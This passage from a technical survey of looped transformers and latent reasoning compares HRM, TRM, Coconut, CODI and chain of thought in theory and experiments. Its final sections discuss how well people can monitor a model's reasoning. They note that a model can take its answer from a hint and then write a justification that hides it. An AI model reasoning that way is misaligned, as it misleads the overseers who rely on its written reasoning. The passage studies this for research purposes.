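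Both models work on a puzzle in up to 16 supervised passes, each containing many steps. After every pass, the model gives a complete answer, and training updates the parameters using the loss on that answer. The next pass starts from the state the last one reached, but no gradient flows back into earlier passes. As in progressive training, the model learns to improve an unfinished solution.

HRM's halting head estimates the value of stopping and the value of continuing. The target for stopping is 1 if the current answer is entirely correct and 0 otherwise. The target for continuing is the higher of the two estimates after the next pass, so computing it takes an extra run of the model. TRM keeps only the first target, so its head predicts whether the answer is correct. In training, this prediction lets the software replace a solved puzzle with a new one. In testing, TRM always runs all 16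 passes, so the head saves no time.

| Test | HRM (%) | TRM (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard Sudoku | 55.0 | 87.4 |
| 30 × 30 mazes | 74.5 | 85.3 |
| ARC-AGI 1 (public puzzles) | 40.3 | 44.6 |

ARC Prize, the organization behind ARC-AGI, tested HRM in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025) and measured a score of 32% on a set of puzzles that is not public. Replacing HRM's two modules with an ordinary transformer of similar size lowered the score by only about five points, so the hierarchy contributed little. The repeated passes mattered much more, particularly in training. Most of the performance came from training on the worked examples that accompany the test puzzles, and training on other puzzles helped little.

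Jolicoeur-Martineau's ablations suggest that TRM's Sudoku score depends more on how gradients flow than on the halting target. When TRM passed gradients through only the last step, as HRM does, its score fell from 87.4% to 56.5%. Restoring HRM's second halting target changed the score by only about a point.

These results are strong evidence that repeated refinement helps small networks learn from little data. They are weaker evidence that it helps networks solve harder problems than those in training, because the Sudoku and maze tests use puzzles of the same size and kind as the training sets.

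## Internal steps compared with written reasoning

A looped model adds computation without adding text. As of 2026, most reasoning language models instead write out intermediate results before answering, and every token goes through the same number of layers. Some methods fall between these two approaches, and a looped model can also write out intermediate results.

### Chain of thought

In 2021, Maxwell Nye and colleagues trained language models to write the intermediate results of a calculation on a "scratchpad" before giving the answer. A year later, Jason Wei and colleagues showed that large models do this without further training if the prompt contains a few worked examples, and called the technique chain-of-thought prompting. Takeshi Kojima and colleagues then found that an instruction to think step by step could replace the examples.

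Since 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning to train models to reason in text, rewarding reasoning that leads to correct answers. These models often write thousands of tokens per question (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026, *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*). Many have an effort setting that makes the reasoning shorter or longer. Even at a fixed setting, the length varies because the model writes until it generates a token that ends the reasoning. This stopping decision is also learned, but it needs no halting head, and no other token has to wait for it inside the network.

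Each written token gives the model another full pass through its layers, but a result computed in the last layer can return to the first layer only as a token. With a vocabulary of 100,000, a token carries at most 17 bits, whereas a hidden state contains thousands of numbers.

### Pause tokens and Coconut

Sachin Goyal and colleagues (2024) studied pause tokens, which carry no content but give the model more computation. The software inserts several copies of the token before the answer and ignores the model's predictions at those positions. The extra positions give attention more places to hold intermediate results. But the pause tokens are all known in advance, so they go through the layers together, and the longest chain of dependent operations does not get longer. This fits an earlier finding, cited in *Learning to Ponder* (He and Tang, 2025), that training with filler tokens helps on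 tasks whose parts can run in parallel.

Coconut, which Shibo Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, removes the token bottleneck by using the model's final hidden state as the next input without first turning it into a word. Each of these hidden inputs is called a latent token. One marker starts the latent reasoning, and after a fixed number of latent tokens, a second marker returns the model to ordinary text. Training starts with written solutions and replaces one written step at a time with a latent token until no written steps remain. A later method, CODI, trains the same model to reason both in text and in latent tokens. It also trains the hidden state just before the answer in one mode to be closer to its counterpart in the other.

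He and Tang's method adds hidden steps to a model without changing its parameters. They compare the model's hidden states under "think step by step" and "answer directly" prompts to get a vector that points from one to the other. After each step, a small controller, much like a halting head, determines whether to add another, smaller multiple of this vector to the hidden state. He and Tang report 30% to 50% fewer tokens on maths and science questions with no loss of accuracy. However, because every step uses the same vector, the steps together only determine how far the hidden state moves in one direction, so they do much less than a pass through a block of layers.

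### One small problem

Suppose a model with 24 layers has to start with 3, add 4, double the result, subtract 5, triple it and add 1. The results of the five steps are 7, 14, 9, 27 and 28. Suppose also that one pass through the layers is enough for one operation but not for two in a row.

| Method | What happens | What the model stores | What grows | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | Five passes, each producing one result as text | The text, and its keys and values | Context length and depth | Worked solutions, or rewards for correct answers |
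| Pause tokens | One pass over the problem and the pauses | Keys and values at the extra positions | Context length only | Ordinary examples with pauses inserted |
| Coconut | Five passes, each producing a hidden state | Hidden states, and their keys and values | Context length and depth | Worked solutions, gradually removed |
| Looped model | Five steps over the same positions | Updated hidden states, often with keys and values for each step | Depth only | Ordinary text |

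Written reasoning, Coconut and the looped model all process the problem through 5 × 24 = 120 layers in sequence. With pause tokens, the depth stays at 24 layers, so under this assumption the model cannot solve the problem no matter how many pause tokens it gets. Real written reasoning takes more than one token per result, since people write "7 × 2 = 14" rather than "14".

The looped model could finish in three steps. In the first, it adds 3 and 4 while other positions merge "double, then subtract 5" into 2*x* − 5 and "triple, then add 1" into 3*x* + 1. The second step gives 2 × 7 − 5 = 9, and the third gives 3 × 9 + 1 = 28. A model that writes out its reasoning could do the same here, because it can make those merges while reading the problem. On a long chain, it would need more passes than the looped model, because after the prompt it processes only one new token per pass, while the looped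 model can keep merging at every position at once.

### What loops and written steps can compute

Saunshi and colleagues proved that, for any ordinary transformer that writes *m* tokens of reasoning, there is a looped transformer that reaches the same output in *m* steps, with slightly more layers and a somewhat larger hidden state. The looped model receives the problem followed by *m* blank tokens. A counter in the hidden state limits each step to changing one blank position, and attention copies the result from the previous position into it. The looped model therefore fills in the blanks with the same tokens the ordinary model would have written.

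The proof assumes a fixed input length and a model that always picks its most probable token. It doesn't show whether training would find such parameters. The construction doesn't save context or arithmetic. The blanks take up as much room as the text would, and with a 20-token problem and five steps, the looped model processes 25 positions five times, or 125 in all, whereas a model that writes out its steps and uses a cache processes about 25.

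Loops save steps when the work can run in parallel. Xu and Sato (2025), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, represent a problem as a graph of operations. Written reasoning can solve it in a number of steps proportional to the number of operations. A looped model or Coconut can do all the operations at one level of the graph together, so its number of steps is proportional to the longest chain of operations in the graph. The running tally of 64 bits described earlier takes 63 operations, which can be done in six parallel rounds.

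They also prove a limit for written reasoning. Let TC^*k* be the class of problems that circuits of depth (log *n*)^*k* can solve, for inputs of length *n*. With about (log *n*)^*k* steps, looped models can solve exactly the problems in TC^*k*, while written reasoning can solve only problems in TC^(*k* − 1). If the two classes differ, looped models are strictly more powerful at that number of steps. Most theorists expect the classes to differ, but nobody has proved it. The result allows a different model for each input length, with a hidden state that grows with the input. A real model has one fixed width and may not have room for all the parallel results.

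Zhu and colleagues give a similar result for deciding which points of a graph are connected. The number of steps their looped construction needs grows with the logarithm of the graph's diameter (the longest of the shortest paths between its points), while the bound they list for written reasoning grows with the square of the number of points. Here too the hidden state grows with the graph, and every token attends to every other, including later ones, whereas Ouro's tokens cannot attend to later ones.

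Written reasoning has a theoretical advantage when randomness helps. To estimate how many settings of a row of switches satisfy some condition, a model can write down random settings, check each one and report the fraction that pass. A looped model's internal steps are deterministic, and it uses randomness only when it picks an output token. Xu and Sato prove that written reasoning can therefore approximate some counts and distributions that loops alone cannot, assuming that randomized methods are more powerful than deterministic ones for these problems.

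In long serial work, where every operation depends on the one before, nothing can be done in parallel, so neither internal steps nor written reasoning has a theoretical advantage in the number of steps. Written reasoning has a practical advantage because models already write thousands of tokens, while the looped language models described above run for between two and a few dozen steps, and some get worse when run for more steps than were used in training.

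A model can also combine internal steps with written reasoning. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (Zhou and Lu, 2026) constructs a looped transformer that performs *L* operations of a simulated computer for each token it writes. This divides both the number of tokens and the required context window by *L*, compared with writing one token per operation. With *L* = 4, a calculation that takes 1,000 written tokens would take 250, though the block would still run 1,000 times. The proof assumes that the input is already in the cache in a particular arrangement, and does not count the computation needed to put it there.

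Zhou and Lu suspect that such a model would be hard to train, though they have not tested this. With four steps per token, three of every four intermediate results never appear as text, so next-token prediction gives them no direct target. Ouro's pretraining partly avoids the problem by scoring a prediction after every step, but the target is always the next token of the text, not the intermediate result.

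### Head-to-head experiments

Xu and Sato also trained small models of both kinds on four problems that have fast parallel solutions. The models that wrote had to learn the steps of a correct algorithm. These are their accuracies in percent:

| Task | Looped, 4 steps | Looped, 6 steps | Looped, 8 steps | Written, 8 steps | Written, 32 steps | Written, 64 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State tracking over 64 moves | 0.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
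| Graph connectivity | 95.8 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 81.0 | 88.2 | 100.0 |
| Arithmetic expressions | 99.4 | 99.5 | 99.7 | 47.3 | 48.2 | 82.5 |
| Edit distance between two strings | 72.9 | 86.2 | 90.7 | 76.5 | 87.5 | 94.8 |

The state-tracking results fit the theory closely. Combining 64 moves in pairs takes six rounds, and the looped model got almost no answers right with four steps and all of them right with six. With 32 written steps, each step has to account for two moves, and the model could do this. With 16, each has to account for four, and accuracy was again 0.8%.

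The table compares numbers of steps, which can take different amounts of computation in the two models. If the models' blocks are the same size, the looped model processes 6 × 64 = 384 positions by running six steps over 64 positions, while the model that writes out its reasoning processes 64 + 32 = 96 by reading 64 tokens and writing 32. The looped model therefore does four times the arithmetic, but in far fewer sequential passes. Xu and Sato argue that steps are still the right unit for waiting time, since generating one token at a time leaves much of the chip idle. That is reasonable for a single user, but less so for a server that fills the idle capacity with other people's requests.

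Written reasoning did better on counting and sampling, as the theory predicts. When asked for random valid colourings of a graph, the model that wrote out its reasoning came closer to choosing all of them equally often, while the looped model repeatedly produced colourings from a smaller set.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe compared Coconut and CODI with written reasoning in two small language models, GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. They used maths problems from a version of GSM8K with solutions written as equations, and logic problems from ProsQA. The logic problems ask which category something belongs to, given a set of linked "every A is a B" statements.

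| Method | Tokens generated, maths | GPT-2, maths (%) | Llama, maths (%) | GPT-2, logic (%) | Llama, logic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 3–4 | 16.8 | 30.1 | 76.0 | 87.8 |
| Written reasoning | 30–31 | 41.6 | 59.4 | 74.2 | 95.2 |
| Coconut | 9–10 | 33.1 | 35.7 | 98.0 | 97.6 |
| CODI | 12–13 | 42.2 | 56.0 | 81.6 | 99.0 |

CODI roughly matched written reasoning on maths with fewer than half as many tokens. Coconut's score with Llama is about ten points below a published one, so the replication may understate Coconut's performance.

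The latent tokens turned out not to matter on the logic problems, although the scores seem to favor them. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe ended the latent reasoning early, even before the first latent token, the models nearly always gave the same answers. The models that reasoned in text needed 47% to 98% of their written steps. Latent models also learn from worked solutions, which the models that answer immediately never see, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained further models on the same data to answer in all three ways: immediately, after latent reasoning, and after written reasoning. In these models, latent reasoning scored within 0.4 points of answering immediately on the logic problems.

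Even on maths, latent reasoning in these three-way models clearly beat an immediate answer in only one of four cases, by 5.9 points. Written reasoning beat latent reasoning by 3.5 to 29.3 points. Learning three modes at once may have hurt the latent one, since the separate models did need some of their latent tokens on maths. Still, the result is good reason to distrust any comparison in which only one side trained on worked solutions. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) likewise found that disturbing Coconut's latent tokens barely changed its answers, and describes the tokens as placeholders.

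None of these experiments matched total computation or involved a large model, so it is still unclear whether a developer with a fixed budget should use it for loops or for longer written reasoning.

Developers can combine internal steps with written reasoning, as Ouro's reasoning versions do. On the 2024 AIME, a school mathematics competition, the 2.6-billion-parameter version solved 52% of the problems with two internal steps per token and 70% with three. As on the olympiad problems above, written reasoning did not make up for having fewer internal steps.

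### Reading the reasoning

Developers read a model's chain of thought to check what the model is doing, but it may not show why the model gave its answer. For example, a model can take the answer from a hint in the question and then write a justification that doesn't mention the hint. Internal steps are certainly part of the computation that produces the answer, but people cannot read them directly.

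Zhu and colleagues argue that Ouro's internal steps are more faithful than written reasoning. They call a thinking process faithful if it is correct and causes the answer, so that changing the reasoning would change the answer. They tested Ouro on 1,000 pairs of Quora questions, many of them ambiguous, by asking whether the two questions in each pair mean the same thing.

Zhu and colleagues first trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a hidden state. For Qwen3-4B-Thinking, an ordinary model that reasons in text, a probe predicted the eventual answer with a score of 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing. They take this to mean that the written reasoning hardly affected the outcome. For Ouro, probes could predict a step's answer from states within that step, but not reliably from the state at the end of the previous step. Ouro's answers also changed between early steps. Steps 2 and 3 agreed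 on 551 of the 1,000 pairs, and steps 2 and 4 agreed on 361. The answers hardly changed after step 4.

The test shows that Ouro's answer was not yet fixed at step 2, but it does not show that the earlier steps caused the final answer, because the researchers changed nothing inside the model. They acknowledge this and call the test an "observational proxy". The agreement figures are also odd for a yes-or-no question. Agreement of 361 in 1,000 means that step 4 reversed step 2's answer 64% of the time, more than the 50% expected from random answers. One possible explanation is that the model leans towards "yes" at one step and "no" at another, which would not be reasoning.

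The result is also in tension with another proposal in the Ouro paper, to screen the model's early predictions for harmful content before the final ones are ready. The paper justifies this by saying that intermediate predictions are well aligned with final ones. That may be true of most tokens, but on these questions the early prediction usually didn't match the final answer, and early screening is less informative the more a model revises its conclusions internally.

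### Decoding looped states

Attempts to read the internal states of looped models have had mixed results. According to *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development* (2026), a 2025 study of a depth-recurrent model doing arithmetic found little sign of a readable chain of thought, and what was readable depended heavily on the layer and the decoding method.

*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) got further with a better method for reading Ouro's internal states. The output layer reads these states well only at the end of a step, where training scored them. For states in the middle of a step, Wang and Reid measured how a small change to the state affects the state at the end of the step, and averaged this effect over 1,000 passages of text. This gives a matrix that translates the earlier state into a form the output layer can read.

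The 2.6-billion-parameter Ouro received the prompt "The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is". In the first step, the lens showed only words such as "boots" and "footwear". In the second, it showed "Italy", which stayed readable in the remaining steps. For 47 + 38, "eighty" was visible at the end of the second step, but the answer did not settle in the middle layers until the fourth. In both cases, the lens showed an intermediate result that the model never wrote.

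Unlike Zhu and colleagues, Wang and Reid also intervened in the models' computation. When they pushed the states in directions that the lens associates with particular words, the models' answers changed as expected, so the lens detects information that the models use. In Huginn, they replaced the input partway through with that of another question. The final prediction changed to the new question's answer in all 30 trials, even when they replaced the input at step 12 of 16. Evidently, each step recomputes Huginn's state from the input more than it preserves a record of past reasoning.

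The lens works over only about two steps in Huginn, and in Ouro it cannot follow a concept from one step to the next. When Wang and Reid used only four lenses for all of Huginn's steps, concepts seemed to build up as the model ran, but the trend disappeared once they fitted a lens for every step. The most detailed examples come from only a handful of prompts, and a list of words such as "Italy" and "lira" does little to explain how the model got from one to the other.

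In *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) studied more models in less depth. In six of the eight models, including all four versions of Ouro, 76% to 89% of the tokens in an answer had their final top prediction after the first step. Huginn reached 33% after one step and needed 8 to 11 of its 16 steps to reach 90%. The top prediction switched about as often on harder maths problems as on easier ones.

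The later steps may still be useful, because much of any answer is predictable wording and the few tokens that change may be the ones that matter. The measurements also used text that the model had generated with all its steps, so every token could draw on earlier tokens that had been fully processed. Luo and Yu (2026), in *Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models*, add that a step's prediction can match the final answer while the scores behind it are still changing, and that matching the final answer does not make a prediction correct.

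Latent tokens have been easier to read than looped states. On the maths problems, Dilgren and Wiegreffe found a complete correct solution among the ten most probable words at each latent token in up to 65–93% of the cases that the models got right. One problem asked how long someone spent on 3 ten-minute crosswords and 8 five-minute sudokus, and Coconut's latent tokens showed 30, then 40, then 70. Solutions were harder to find when the answer was wrong, so a readable trace is a sign that the answer is right. The latent tokens are probably readable largely because Coconut and CODI are both trained on written solutions. Training a looped model on ordinary text does not push it in the same way to arrange its states in the order a person would write the steps.

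Looped models that also write leave a trace that people can read, with hidden computation between the tokens, as all other language models do. The two Ouro models run 96 and 192 layers per token, and Llama 3.1 405B, which has no loop, runs 126. Measured in layers per token, a model that loops a few times hides about as much computation as a large ordinary model. Hidden computation is a greater concern in models that run many more steps per token and write correspondingly less.
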